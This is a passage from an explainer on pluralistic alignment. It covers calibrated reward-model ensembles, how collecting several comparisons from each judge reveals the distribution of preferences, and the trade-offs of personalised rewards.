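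The ensemble need not grow with the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. For intuition, suppose we draw m people at random and use their rankings. The expected squared error for a pair that splits p to 1 − p is then p(1 − p)/m, which is at most 1/(4m). So 25 people are enough to keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01, however large the population. A second theorem shows that developers can leave out extreme outliers and stay nearly calibrated.

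In experiments, the ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward. That reward is easy to beat because it implies that either everyone or nobody prefers y, so its squared error for a 60–40 split is at least 0.16. Comparing the ensembles with the probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model would be more informative.

Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such an ensemble. A developer can show one response from each policy, combine them into a consensus statement, match a user to the closest policy, or pick a policy at random for each answer. Picking at random has the same drawback as the proportional rule, since users often get a policy meant for somebody else.

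The main objection is that a calibrated ensemble may describe people who don't exist. The two populations that Kim and colleagues compared have the same pairwise shares, so an ensemble for either one is perfectly calibrated for the other. If two-thirds of people rank the responses A-B-C and the rest rank them C-B-A, nobody likes B best. A calibrated ensemble could still give a third of its weight to a function that puts B first, and more comparisons of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

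### Why each person needs to answer more than once

The totals for each pair don't record which answers came from the same person. If a developer asks each judge to compare both A with B and B with C, a third of judges in the first of those two populations will prefer A to B and B to C, compared with two-thirds in the second. One extra question per person is therefore enough to distinguish the populations, even though their totals for each pair are identical.

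With three responses, two comparisons per person can reveal what share of people hold each ranking, if different people get different pairs of comparisons. Only someone with the ranking A-B-C prefers both A to B and B to C, and the same reasoning works for the other five rankings. With more responses, developers need assumptions about how preferences are structured. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, who assume that each person's reward is linear in known features. Under this assumption and mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, but one is not.

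Other questions can supply similar information. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals nearly everything about the distribution.

These requirements are modest, but they affect how developers should collect data. The proportional rule and Stackelberg learning need only the pairwise shares. Those shares are also enough to calibrate an ensemble, but if its functions are supposed to correspond to real groups, developers need to know which answers came from the same judge. A dataset that omits judges' identities, or includes only one answer from each judge, can't provide this information.

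### Rewards for individual users

Personalisation separates people the most, by estimating a reward for each user. In the 51–49 example, one question shows which response a user prefers, and each user can then get the one they prefer. In the cycle of 45%, 30% and 25%, the developer can first ask each user to compare A with B. The 30% who prefer B must have the ranking B-C-A. The other 70% need a second question, comparing A with C, so users answer 1.7 questions on average.

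Real preferences are harder to learn, and no user will answer enough questions to train a reward model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few reward components from everyone's data and estimate only how much weight each user gives them. If the components are brevity, detail and caution, a handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Other methods represent the user as a short list of numbers or make small adjustments to a shared model. All of these methods need several comparisons from the user they serve, whereas an ensemble can learn about groups from anonymous people, as long as the data keeps each person's answers together.

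Ensembles and personalised rewards are both based on the idea that a group's cycle comes from pooling data from distinct people, and both remove the cycle by separating those people. Neither removes a cycle within one person's preferences, so a single score per response would fit the preferences of May's students or Tversky's first participant no better if the developer knew exactly who they were.

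Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what users see and reinforce the views they already hold, and note calls to limit it. Personalisation is also limited as a way to settle questions that affect people other than the user, such as whether a model should help with a risky request. If people disagree about that, giving each user the answer they prefer decides the matter in favour of whoever is asking.
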